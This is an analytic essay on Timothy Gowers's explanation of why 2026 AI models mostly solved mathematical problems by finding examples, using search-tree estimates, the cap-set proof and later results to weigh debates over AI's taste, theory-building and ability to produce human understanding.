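On 12 August, days after OpenAI's ten results, Gowers tried to work out what kind of problem the models were good at. He began by noting that almost all the most famous problems they had solved had ended in an example or a counterexample: the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, the non-sofic group, and a result about colouring. In the colouring problem, every pair of people in a group is joined by a link in one of k colours, and the aim is to find how large the group must be to guarantee that some three people are all joined in the same colour. With two colours the answer is six. OpenAI's model proved that the answer grows faster than any exponential function of k, by showing that very large groups can avoid such a trio. Gowers, who had once worked on the problem, had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

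Gowers stressed that the models could also prove general theorems, and said only that the best of these were mostly not as good as the best examples. A prominent exception came that same month, when Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the share of the zeta function's zeros proven to obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, a result that requires a general argument.

Gowers argues that finding one object is not a logically simpler task than covering every case. He compares two theorems that have almost the same logical form. In the 1930s Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. In 1981 Efim Gluskin answered a question about how different two ways of measuring length in n-dimensional space can be. A standard measure of the difference is never more than n, and he proved that it can reach a fixed fraction of n in every dimension.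 Written out formally, both theorems have the form "there is a number such that, for every n (or every large enough n), certain objects exist", yet mathematicians regard Vinogradov's result as a theorem and Gluskin's as an example.

The two differ in where the difficulty lies. Vinogradov had to make three primes add up to a number he did not choose, whereas Gluskin could easily produce spaces of dimension n and only had to work to make them differ. Gowers adds that mathematicians constantly look for objects while proving general theorems, for instance when they need a stronger statement to make an induction work. A special gift for existence statements would therefore help with nearly everything, so it would not explain the pattern.

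The pattern is less clear than it looks, because whether a success counts as a counterexample depends on what people believed beforehand. Gowers thinks few experts strongly believed that every group was sofic, so he prefers to call OpenAI's group the first example of a non-sofic group. The colouring result was a counterexample for people who expected exponential growth, but for Gowers, whose own work had gone in the direction that turned out to be right, it was an example of what he weakly expected.

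### Eight ways to find an example

Gowers's own explanation is that models know a great deal of mathematics and can make far more failed attempts than a person can. They should therefore do best where the right method is to try many ideas, none especially novel, until one works. For now, people would keep an advantage where the method is to dig deeper into one problem until the solution becomes clear. As evidence, he cites experts who were amazed by a solution and then realised that a colleague with a small hint could have found it. To see which kinds of search suit a model, he lists eight ways to look for an example.

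| Way of finding an example | What it involves | Gowers's guess about models |
|---|---|---|
| Use a stock example | Run through standard objects until one works | Well suited |
| Combine known pieces | Take products, quotients or limits of standard objects | No guess |
| Leave the object unspecified | Start proving that it works, and fix its features as the proof requires them | Need for judgement |
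| Try to prove the opposite | Find where the proof breaks and look for an object there | Need for judgement |
| Approximate repeatedly | Guess, diagnose what is wrong, guess again | Need for judgement |
| Build step by step | Meet an endless list of easy requirements one at a time | Well suited |
| Choose at random | Show that a random object is likely to work | Well suited, unless the probabilities need new ideas |
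| Choose a typical object | Show that the objects that fail are rare | Well suited |

Gowers presents these as guesses based on what models know and how fast they work. His exception for random choice is large. Gluskin's spaces were random, and the influential part of his work was seeing which random spaces to use and proving that they differ enough. The unit distance construction, one of the most famous successes, seems best described as a combination of known pieces. Gowers doesn't judge that approach, so the construction is little help in assessing the guesses in the table.

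### The search tree

In the three methods that need judgement, a mathematician must repeatedly decide whether the current approach is worth continuing. Gowers describes the possible lines of attack as a search tree, in which every step opens several further steps. Someone with a good nose for promising approaches abandons most branches early, which he calls pruning. He argues that people would keep an advantage only where the tree is too large to search with moderate ability and brute force, but a good nose can prune it to a manageable size.

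Suppose, as an invented example, that each step offers 10 options, a proof takes 20 steps, and only one path leads to it. A computer that tested a billion of the 10²⁰ paths each second would need about 3,000 years to test them all. If the searcher keeps only the two options it judges most promising at each step, 2²⁰ paths remain, about a million, and testing them takes a thousandth of a second. But the searcher may discard the right option. If it keeps the right option at each step with probability 0.9, it does so at all 20 steps with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so a single search will probably fail. With ten independent searches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.878¹⁰, or about 0.73, and together they test only about ten million paths.

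In general, a searcher who keeps m options at each step, and keeps the right one with probability p, must on average test about

(m / p)ᵈ

paths to find a proof that is d steps long. Cutting at random gains nothing. Keeping two options out of ten by chance gives p = 0.2, so m / p is 10, the same as with no cutting at all. The ratio m / p therefore measures the quality of a nose in this example, from 10 for none to 1 for a perfect one. A mathematician who can try a thousand lines of attack needs a ratio of about 1.4 to find a 20-step proof. The computer above managed with 2.2.

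A longer proof of 60 steps would take the computer about 20,000 years with a ratio of 2.2, but under a minute with a ratio of 1.5. Almost nothing can make up for mediocre judgment about which approaches are promising when a proof is long, though speed can when it is short. Gowers therefore expects any lasting human advantage to lie in problems with deep trees and many branches.

The example overstates the computer's ability in one way, because copies of the same model are not independent. If a model always discards the right branch on a particular problem, running ten searches instead of one will not help. The example also understates the computer's ability, because a searcher who knows more theorems can cover in one step what would take someone else ten. A problem that requires a deep search from a specialist may therefore require a shallower one from a model that has read the neighbouring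 fields.

### Why a nose might not develop

Gowers's direct evidence that models could not fully judge which approaches were promising came from using ChatGPT 5.6 Pro on open problems. It often proposed approaches that sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. Its answers would also end with the claim that it had not solved the problem but had reduced it to a narrower, more precise question. This impressed him less after it had happened five times without obvious progress. This is one expert's experience with a model sold to the public, and OpenAI had a stronger one in-house at the time. It is still useful because announcements leave out failures like these.

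He gives two reasons why the skill may not emerge as models grow. Published proofs leave out the thinking that led to them, so a model trained on them gets few examples of fruitful and fruitless directions. And a model that knows a great deal and searches quickly has less need to rule out unpromising approaches, so training may never teach it to do so.

The first reason applies best when a model is trained to imitate text. In reinforcement learning, rewarding successful attempts also favours the choices of direction they contain. Gowers notes that human researchers learn to judge which approaches are promising mostly by doing, and he does not say why a model that practises on millions of problems could not do the same. He could answer that a reward for the final result alone does not separate the good decisions within an attempt from the bad ones, and that problems short enough to practise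 on by the million may be too short to require discarding many approaches.

Gowers's point about incentives depends on how long an attempt may be. If a model could search without limit, it would face no penalty for wasting an hour. With a limit, an attempt that uses its whole allowance on a dead end gets no reward, so training should favour models that give up on bad ideas sooner. The strength of this pressure would depend on how tight the limit is relative to the problem.

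Gowers suggests deliberately adding to the pressure. Developers could penalise a model for exploring too many dead ends, or for taking the answer from the literature, and see whether it then solved different kinds of problems. But dead ends are hard to define. One of his own eight methods is to begin by trying to prove the opposite of what you want, expecting to fail, and a crude penalty would discourage this.

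He also proposes an experiment with a weaker model that developers have partly shielded from the mathematical literature. When a strong model produces what looks like a deep idea, nobody can be sure that it had not read a similar argument. He would give the weaker model a carefully designed set of problems and see whether the ones it solved had anything in common. If they were mainly problems with shallow trees, his account would gain support. However, a weak model might fail the others for many reasons besides poor judgment about which approaches are promising, so the problems would need to be matched for difficulty in every other respect, and he concedes that the test would not be easy.

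Records of how the models work could help too, but the ones companies publish leave out the models' private reasoning. *How the one-half result was found*, Anthropic's 68-page transcript of one of the Claude agents that worked on the zeta function, contains none of it, for example. At one point the transcript shows nothing for 32 minutes before the agent reports a theorem, so readers can't tell what it tried and dropped in that time.

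### What Gowers does not claim

Gowers writes that he makes no assertions of the form "LLMs will never be able to do X". He says that within a year or two models may judge which approaches are promising as well as humans do, but that there "may be a hurdle" they might not clear as easily as earlier ones. He also admits that he may look as though he is clinging to a hope.

Press reports have been less careful. The news site The Decoder summarised the post as top mathematicians calling language models strong calculators but poor creative thinkers. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* objects that Gowers had been "flattened into a sceptic" for the second time in three weeks. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), from the same month, was truly sceptical and held that models were nowhere near as capable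 as experienced academic mathematicians. By contrast, the mathematician Michael Harris writes on his blog Silicon Reckoner that Gowers has thought since 1999 that a mathematics without mathematicians is very likely, though the prospect does not make him particularly happy.

### The cap-set test

Gowers would be confident that models had cleared the hurdle if one produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. A cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line, in a space where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and arithmetic wraps round, so that 2 + 1 = 0. In the card game Set, which uses the four-dimensional version, each of the 81 cards is a point, and you can lay out at most 20 without a winning trio. In n dimensions there are 3ⁿ points, and before 2016 the best upper limit on the size of a cap set was smaller than that only by a factor slightly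 larger than n.

That May, Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach introduced a new method for a related problem. Within days Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt, working separately, used it to show that a cap set has at most about 2.756ⁿ points. In 1,000 dimensions, this lowered the upper limit on the share of the space a cap set can fill from about a thousandth to less than one part in 10³⁶.

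Tao soon recast the proof in a form that takes a few lines. Three points x, y and z lie on a line, or are all the same point, exactly when x + y + z = 0. Within a cap set, then, the sum is zero only when the three points are the same. Now consider the product, over all n coordinates, of

1 − (xᵢ + yᵢ + zᵢ)²

which equals 1 when x + y + z = 0 and 0 otherwise. Multiplied out, it is a sum of terms of total degree at most 2n, so in every term at least one of x, y and z appears with degree at most 2n/3. This lets us group the terms into at most 3M simple pieces, where M, the number of different low-degree expressions, is about 2.756ⁿ. But a function that singles out the triples of identical points in a set needs at least as many such pieces as the set has points. The cap set therefore has at most 3M points.

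Almost any mathematics student could follow these steps, but nobody had found them in decades of trying. Gowers recalls that the method was utterly different from anything he had thought of trying, and that a flurry of activity followed as people learnt what it could do. In his conclusion, he says he is generally looking for methods that are new and surprising, seem natural in hindsight, and are hard to find by accident.

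This test is demanding, but it depends on what Gowers himself had considered trying, so it works better in combinatorics, his own field, than in number theory. The 2016 result also shows how experts could disagree about whether a model had passed. Ellenberg and Gijswijt adapted a method that others had published days before. If a model had taken their step, experts could have correctly said that the key idea was already in the literature.

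### The results since August

In August, Gowers had noted that there was no flood of results. One came eight weeks later, on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

That figure deserves some caution, because Leech and colleagues count as general any result that proves or disproves a universal statement. Gowers's contrast between Vinogradov and Gluskin shows that logical form is a poor guide to what mathematicians would call an example, so some of the remaining 79% may be examples in his sense. The best-known results are harder to count as examples, and two of them are general arguments. One, the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", excludes zeros of the zeta function from a strip of fixed width, where earlier mathematicians could exclude them only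 from a region that narrows. Another establishes that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quotes a mathematician saying that a human who had proved the first would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked".

The Riemann hypothesis and VP versus VNP followed in November, both as general theorems. After that, the most famous AI results were no longer nearly all examples, though AI has continued to produce examples, such as the exotic four-dimensional spheres of December. Gowers had included the predominance of examples as a fact that any explanation had to fit, so its disappearance does not refute his explanation. But it does remove the main observation that the explanation was meant to account for.

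The amount of computing used for the October results is better evidence about nose. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result used about three hours of ordinary computing on average, very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens of text. If sketching one path to a proof takes a thousand tokens, the model could try at most 20,000 paths. With ten options at each of 20 steps, it would need a ratio m / p of about 1.6 to find the proof within that limit, whereas a searcher without a nose has a ratio of 10. Brute force alone is therefore not a credible explanation. Either the model discards bad branches quite well, or its wide knowledge makes the trees much shallower than in this example.

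A version of Gowers's view could still be right, because OpenAI's model solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, or about 9%. Those may have been mostly shallow problems, with most of the deep ones left unsolved. To find out, someone would have to examine the unsolved problems and see which ones people later solve, and how.

Experts who looked at the October papers also disagree about whether the ideas are new. Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), calls the solutions to two of the problems "deeply creative", although both use a trick of his own, replacing one kind of geometric object with another. He writes that the two problems could not be further apart and that he was stunned. Noticing that a trick fits a distant problem could come from a good sense of which approaches are promising or from trying every trick on every problem, and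 the finished proof looks the same either way. Leech and colleagues quote one reader who judged the originality of the quasi-Riemann paper to be "nothing much". The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, takes for granted that the 372 papers contain clever new ideas, and expects people to use them in all sorts of ways once they understand them.

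The proof of the Riemann hypothesis easily meets part of the cap-set standard, because its bound on the error in counting primes is the best possible. Its method seems less novel, as far as anyone can tell yet. The argument descends from Stepanov's, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, said that "it basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years". That sounds like the breadth of knowledge Gowers already credited to models, though the scale may be larger than he had in mind. Claude's chain of theta lifts is the most likely candidate for a surprising idea. There are also signs of a flurry of activity. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture on the proof on 1 December, according to Plus Magazine's *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. So far they are trying to follow the proof, whereas in 2016 people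 were soon using the new cap-set method on other problems.

The proof is also weak evidence that a model can judge which approaches are promising, because Alpöge supplied much of that judgment. Quanta Magazine contrasts his repeated attempts with Claude, in which his expertise played a major role, with the October results, almost all of which came from a simple prompt. The October results are less famous, but they are better evidence of what a model can do without human guidance, though OpenAI has said that the most celebrated of them, the quasi-Riemann result, did not come from its standard procedure.

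VP versus VNP is a better candidate in one respect, because two companies announced proofs on the same day. If their searches were independent, a lucky accident is less likely. Complexity theorists will need longer to decide whether the method seems natural in hindsight.

Some AI searches for examples have also had only limited success. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Quanta Magazine presents the race as a sign of AI's current limits. The result fits Gowers's account, which predicts that when the space to search is huge, searching quickly with a known idea brings gains but no breakthrough.

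Gowers (2026) leads a group at Cambridge that has tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by understanding how people do it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, written on 17 September, before any of the autumn's results, he conceded that language models could now clearly prove such theorems without the group's insights, and that one of the main motivations for its work had gone. He called this swallowing the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods with more computing power end up beating methods built on human understanding. Gowers discloses that OpenAI gives him early and free access to its models but has never paid him. His concession makes it less important whether models have a human-like sense of which approaches are promising, since they may reach the same theorems without one. It does not settle whether they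 can reach the theorems that require the deepest searches.

### Outside mathematics

Gowers confines his argument to mathematics, but others have extended it. The Next Web concludes that machines are winning where the method is to try many things, and adds that people find flaws in cryptography the same way. The extension is reasonable, because someone who thinks they have broken a cipher can test whether their attack works.

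Speed can make up for lacking a nose for promising approaches only if somebody, or some program, can recognise success afterwards. In the search-tree example, ten searches raised the chance of success from 0.12 to 0.73 only because a check could identify the one that had worked. Suppose instead that a model writes ten strategic plans, each with a 0.12 chance of being good, and nobody can tell the good ones from the bad. Picking one of them leaves the chance at 0.12, however many the model writes. In open-ended work, recognising success takes much the same judgement that the speed was supposed to replace.

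We therefore most need to know how far the October results depended on such a check. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, complained the next day that OpenAI had not said whether its model wrote each proof in one go or went back and forth with Lean. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, concluded that the system might be a step towards general intelligence or might be "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain". If Lean rejected thousands of failed proofs along the way, the model's judgment of which approaches were promising may have mattered little, and we should expect less of the model where Lean can't check its work. If the model usually found a correct proof without many failed attempts, it was judging its own approaches, and that skill might be useful elsewhere. OpenAI published the prompts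 and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 problems.

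## Other abilities mathematicians say are missing

Even a model with perfect mathematical intuition would need a problem to work on. In most of the results so far, a person posed the problem, often decades earlier, and people had to work out afterwards what the solution meant. Mathematicians who doubt that AI can do their whole job therefore name three further abilities: choosing problems well, building theories, and producing understanding that people can use.

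On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published the best-known statement on the subject. Tao, one of the signatories, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), and more than 7,200 people had signed it within five days. The medallists wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding, and that mass-producing answers could work against that goal.

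The medallists accept that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields. They object that companies use famous problems as a benchmark, while mathematicians use them as landmarks that show how far understanding has come.

People in this debate often confuse claims about ability with claims about value. One good theory built by AI would refute the claim that AI cannot build theories, but no demonstration by a machine could refute the claim that people should go on building them. Some statements could be either kind of claim. The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences published a report in October, and Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quoted the Academy's view that human expertise in finding promising questions "will remain essential". That could mean that AI will not manage to find such questions, or that we should not leave the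 task to AI. Only the first reading bears on whether AI's success in mathematics carries over to other work.

### Choosing problems well

Mathematicians use the word taste for the sense of which problems, definitions and directions are worth pursuing, including which true statements matter. In 1940 the number theorist G. H. Hardy gave an example of a true statement that he thought held nothing for a serious mathematician. The only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their own reversals are 8712 (4 × 2178) and 9801 (9 × 1089), apart from numbers that end in 0 or read the same both ways. A computer can confirm this in under a second. It can just as easily check a proof that there are infinitely many primes, a fact that led mathematicians to ask how the primes are spread out and eventually to the Riemann hypothesis. A proof assistant can confirm that both statements are true, but it doesn't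 help mathematicians choose between them.

Litt (2026) wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* in September that AI was "arguably" worse than people at asking questions. In October, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), two members of MIT's mathematics department, argued in *Mathematics of the Future* that society would still need mathematicians to formulate and rank questions, though they allowed that AI might eventually do both better. Gangloff (2026) gives the clearest grounds for thinking AI lacks this ability in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, a preprint of 3 November. Gangloff observes that the year's AI contributions all pursued a fixed objective that someone had stated within an existing framework. Mathematicians also explore without an objective, and what they choose to define and ask changes the framework itself.

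The record fits this description, but it has another explanation. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who joined OpenAI in 2024, wrote in *Math after AI*, an August 2026 post on Windows on Theory, that solving open problems is the most straightforward way to dispel doubts about AI. A company that wants to convince sceptics will therefore have its models work on famous open problems, and we learn little about which problems the models would have chosen. Barak added that anyone who believes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems is "bound to be disappointed". He gave no example of a good problem posed by AI, so this is a prediction.

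Models can choose problems. At a summit at OpenAI in August, Litt (2026, *The End of Mathematics*) pointed out that a user can already ask Codex to pick some conjectures, resolve them and check the work, and can produce several short papers a day this way, which hardly anyone reads. He also noted that people and models often converge on the same targets. Three groups produced very similar proofs of one conjecture in probability almost simultaneously, and Anthropic replicated many of the results that OpenAI had announced. This suggests that people and models in 2026 were choosing problems by the same criteria, fame and feasibility. But people made most of these choices, so the convergence is weak evidence about the models' own taste.

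The most direct measurement is in Gangloff's paper, which tests whether software can predict which theorems mathematicians single out in Mathlib, the Lean library. Contributors usually list a Mathlib file's main results at the top, and 3,205 theorems are marked this way. Gangloff recorded simple features of each theorem, such as the length of its statement and proof, how many layers of earlier results it depends on, and how many areas of mathematics its proof draws on. A weighted sum of these features ranked a marked theorem above an unmarked one from the same area in 78% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A 2024 language model shown only the statement reached 76%, and combining the two gave 81%. Predictions were slightly better for theorems that have a name or appear on lists of landmark results.

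Two further findings make taste look less mysterious than mathematicians sometimes suggest. First, counting how often later theorems used a result did not improve the predictions, so whatever makes a theorem stand out is already visible once someone has proved it. Second, the preferences are largely shared. A single set of weights kept between 91% and 99% of the predictive signal for all three ways of singling out theorems, and algebraists and probabilists did not have separate tastes. The shared weights favour deep proofs that draw on many areas and are long relative to what they prove.

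A success rate of 78% is of limited help when good theorems are rare. Suppose an AI system proves 1,000 theorems, including 20 that mathematicians would single out as good, and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. If the scores of good and ordinary theorems follow bell curves of the same width, about eight of the 20 will be among the 100, compared with two if the system had chosen at random. Someone would still have to find those eight among the 100, and the other 12 would be discarded.

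The task was also easier than a researcher's. Someone had already judged every theorem in Mathlib worth writing down, so the software only had to separate main results from supporting ones. Most of the features the software used describe a finished proof, which a mathematician deciding what to work on does not have. The language model's 76% is more relevant because the model needed only the theorem's statement. Newer models may do better.

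Research groups are already building systems that propose conjectures. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026), for instance, the guidance encodes how theorems build on one another. Scoring what such systems produce is hard. Under the grading instructions in *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026), the grader compares each conjecture with the theorem that the original mathematicians went on to prove, and many conjectures that are "quite different from the expected theorem but not clearly bad" get 0.5 out of 1. This is a sensible way to test whether a system can arrive at ideas people have already had, but a conjecture that opened a new direction would probably get a middling mark. In June, the mathematicians behind First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, wrote in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) that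 they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

Taste in choosing research directions may take decades to test. Barak recalls Hardy writing in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory, which has since become the basis of public-key cryptography. Barak argues from such cases that even if communities of AI scholars could replace human ones at no loss, we could not verify this any time soon. We can test now whether a model predicts what mathematicians admire, but not whether it would choose directions as fruitful as theirs.

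### Building theories

Building a theory means creating the concepts people use to pose and understand problems. A standard example comes from factoring. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, so 6 is 2 × 3 and nothing else. This fails in the larger system of numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. There, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down any further.

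In the nineteenth century Ernst Kummer and Richard Dedekind restored unique factorization with a new concept, the ideal. Dedekind's ideals are collections of numbers in which adding two members, or multiplying a member by anything in the system, always gives another member. Ideals can be multiplied, and every ideal except zero factors into prime ideals in only one way. In this system, 2 corresponds to P × P, 3 to Q × R, 1 + √−5 to P × Q, and 1 − √−5 to P × R, where P, Q and R are prime ideals. Both ways of writing 6 therefore become P × P × Q × R.

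A definition is neither true nor false. Lean would accept Dedekind's definition, but it would also accept thousands of useless ones, and you couldn't tell from the check that Dedekind's would come to organise much of algebra. The number systems in OpenAI's unit distance construction come from the theory that grew out of his definition.

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia and founded a machine-learning company, describes the same kind of work from his own experience. In his April 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*, he recalls a theorem from an unpublished paper of his on Garside theory, a specialised part of algebra. The proof takes a few pages, and stating the theorem was no harder. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. He later used one of those definitions to prove a well-known conjecture,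 which made his reputation. He calls his later self, who proved the conjecture, "a social parasite" of the earlier self who wrote the definitions.

De Toffoli and Duede observed that proof and understanding no longer go together. Bessis similarly argues that a hard proof used to guarantee that its author had found a new concept, but no longer does. His evidence that models can prove theorems without inventing concepts comes from Litt's February essay, *Mathematics in the library of Babel*, which compares human and AI solutions to the first batch of First Proof problems. Litt writes that the human authors often invented useful objects and terminology along the way, "while the models usually just plow ahead".

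That observation is about the models of early 2026, which newer models have since overtaken, but there may be a lasting reason for it. People need concepts because they cannot keep a long argument in mind. Barak points out that abstraction lets brains much like those of cave dwellers grasp quantum mechanics. A model that can carry out thousands of steps without losing track has less need to invent concepts as shorthand, just as, on Gowers's account, a model that searches quickly has less need of a nose for promising approaches. The great length of the Riemann proof is consistent with this. Still, a model that does not need concepts may be able to produce them when asked, and nobody asked for them in that proof.

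Zahavy argues that language models have mastered deduction and finding patterns in data but not abduction, by which he means the jump from experience to new axioms, as in Einstein's discovery of general relativity. He suggests that models would need to understand the physical world to make such a jump. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026), a position paper from August, discusses this argument and questions whether mathematical invention relies on one such capacity or several. Zahavy's account seems to fit the invention of ideals poorly, since Kummer and Dedekind started from a specific breakdown in arithmetic, not from physical experience. If there are several capacities, models may already have some of them, and no single achievement would show that they had them all.

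The Fields medallist Peter Scholze, whom Bessis quotes, says he cares most about definitions, but that pure thought cannot find the right ones. He says you have to detect problems where progress requires a new concept. This is some reason for optimism about AI, because systems that work on hard problems every day are well placed to meet such obstacles. There is less reason for optimism if the systems can get past them with very long arguments instead of new concepts.

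There is some direct evidence that a machine can build up a body of useful results from almost nothing. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, June 2026) describes a program that starts with only axioms and rules of inference, with no human mathematics to imitate. It searches for proofs, adds the theorems that look useful to its library, and uses them in the next round of search. It found tens of thousands of theorems and used them to prove benchmark problems written by people.

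The program builds a library but not a theory like Dedekind's, because it proves new statements about concepts it already has. Its method does suggest how a computer could check part of theory-building. Developers could reward a model for definitions that shorten later proofs, since proof length can be measured automatically. Gangloff warns that measures such as compression have obvious counterexamples when used alone. For example, abbreviating a clumsy expression that keeps recurring would save space but explain nothing. Even so, training can make progress with an imperfect measure, as it did for computer code.

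Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), gives the most enthusiastic testimony on the other side. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) wrote in September that the AI systems he had worked with were "already producing beautiful new ideas", and that these ideas went well beyond quick versions of arguments a strong researcher would already understand. Theories often begin with a beautiful idea in a proof, though the idea alone is not yet a theory.

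Gowers's own work gives another reason to think the barrier here is lower than people assume. *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, an essay he wrote a quarter of a century ago, divides mathematicians into problem-solvers, who see understanding mainly as a means of solving problems, and theory-builders, who see solving problems mainly as a means of understanding. In graph theory, which he gives as an example of a problem-solving subject, a beginner can grasp the basic object at once. In algebraic number theory and geometry, according to a passage that the University of St Andrews reproduces, progress often comes from "clever combinations of a wide range of existing results", something models are good at. The subjects that theory-builders have developed furthest may therefore suit a model with broad knowledge of the literature better than graph theory does, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis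 came from one of them. But using an existing theory differs from building one, and the difference matters more as models move into fields with fewer theories to draw on.

### Producing understanding that people can use

In his post about the medallists' letter, Gowers agrees with the medallists that people learn a great deal from thinking about a problem, whether or not they solve it. His example is his own attempt, at about 11, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He started by writing down the differences between successive cubes. For 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, these are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are 6 and 6. He then found by experiment that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to the constant 1 × 2 × … × n. He got no closer to proving the theorem, but when his teachers reached difference sequences and polynomials,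 he understood them far better than he would have otherwise.

An AI proof does not give anyone that experience. FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* (2026) quoted Tao, who spoke at Harvard on 16 November, as saying that AI was becoming very good at the part of mathematics that can be objectively verified, but that its way of working "does not produce human understanding". He also said that "AI still cannot write a good textbook". The textbook remark is a claim about ability that a good AI-written textbook would make false, but his point about understanding would still hold if nobody read the book.

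The evidence that AI explains mathematics badly is mixed. In February Litt found that many correct AI solutions were so badly written that they were extremely hard to check, and that their main ideas were often unclear. Since then AI has helped to explain the Jacobian counterexample within days, but the prose version of the Riemann proof that Claude helped draft was far too long for anyone to read. The length and difficulty of the Riemann argument probably account for much of the difference between these two cases.

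Henry Cohn, a mathematician known for his work on sphere packing, gives a practical reason why explanations matter. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), he argues that the usefulness of mathematics can't be separated from understanding it, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. Suppose an engineer who designs pipelines asks an AI system whether the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, and the answer is yes. Whether this matters for her pipeline depends on which starting conditions cause the breakdown and whether real water could ever reach them. She will think to ask about these only if she already knows something about the proof.

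The strongest reply comes from Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but says that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they have not fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. On this view, an AI proof is one more tool that people can use before they understand it, and many mathematicians may then have to work together to interpret it.

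Nguyen is right that no individual understands everything they use. But in the classification, whoever wrote each part understood it at the time and could answer questions about it. There may be nobody to ask about the parts of the Riemann proof that Alpöge has not mastered. Nguyen's argument therefore depends on whether AI can answer questions about its own proofs well enough to stand in for a human author. If it can, Cohn's engineer could learn what she needs from it, though she would still have to put in the effort.

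This ability should be fairly easy to test compared with taste. Researchers could give two groups of students different explanations of the same theorem and see which group does better on new problems, though this would take weeks and the results would be noisy. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes that mathematicians define "motivated explanation" more firmly and give new and compelling ones the sort of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had. An agreed standard would also make it easier to judge and train AI systems. If Wei's law holds, AI will meet a clearer standard sooner.

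### What people should go on doing

Gowers agreed with much of the medallists' letter but refused to sign it, for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. His main objection was that the letter might make understanding seem the right goal and problem-solving a lesser one. He thinks mathematicians fall everywhere between the two, that this range has been good for the subject, and that he should not have to regard his own temperament as wrong. He shares the signatories' sense of crisis and worries that the dispute could bitterly divide the community.

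Mark Braverman of Princeton makes the purest argument from value. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, wrote on 4 December that a machine "cannot decide what matters to *us*". He accepts that AI can help to explore and evaluate questions, and says the point is not to stay ahead of what it can generate, even in proposing good questions. In his view, mathematicians' job is to keep deciding what they find worthwhile, even if outsiders call this moving the goalposts. He writes that if someone invented alchemy at noon and the price of gold collapsed by dinner, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating.

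Braverman is right that no result could refute this claim, so it isn't evidence of a limit on AI. Even if Gangloff's software predicted mathematicians' preferences perfectly, it would still be predicting their decisions, not making them. In practice, though, its predictions could start to shape those preferences, because busy people might read whatever it ranked highest.

Litt, who takes the possibility of very capable AI most seriously, asks the reader to imagine a machine that proves theorems, knows what people find interesting, asks deeper questions than they do and writes beautiful expositions. He thinks human mathematicians would still be needed, because the machine would not by itself give people an understanding of its answers. He also thinks it unwise for universities to reward theory-building and exposition just because AI is currently weaker at them, since universities change much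 more slowly than models do. Etingof and Gerovitch reach a similar position. They allow that AI might take over the ranking of questions, but call the cultural function of mathematics "irreducibly human".

The medallists say that scientists and people in creative work face similar issues. This is plausible as a claim about value. We may want historians to keep writing history for what they and their students learn by doing it, even if AI writes it better. But the letter is not evidence that AI will not write history well.

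### How far to trust the witnesses

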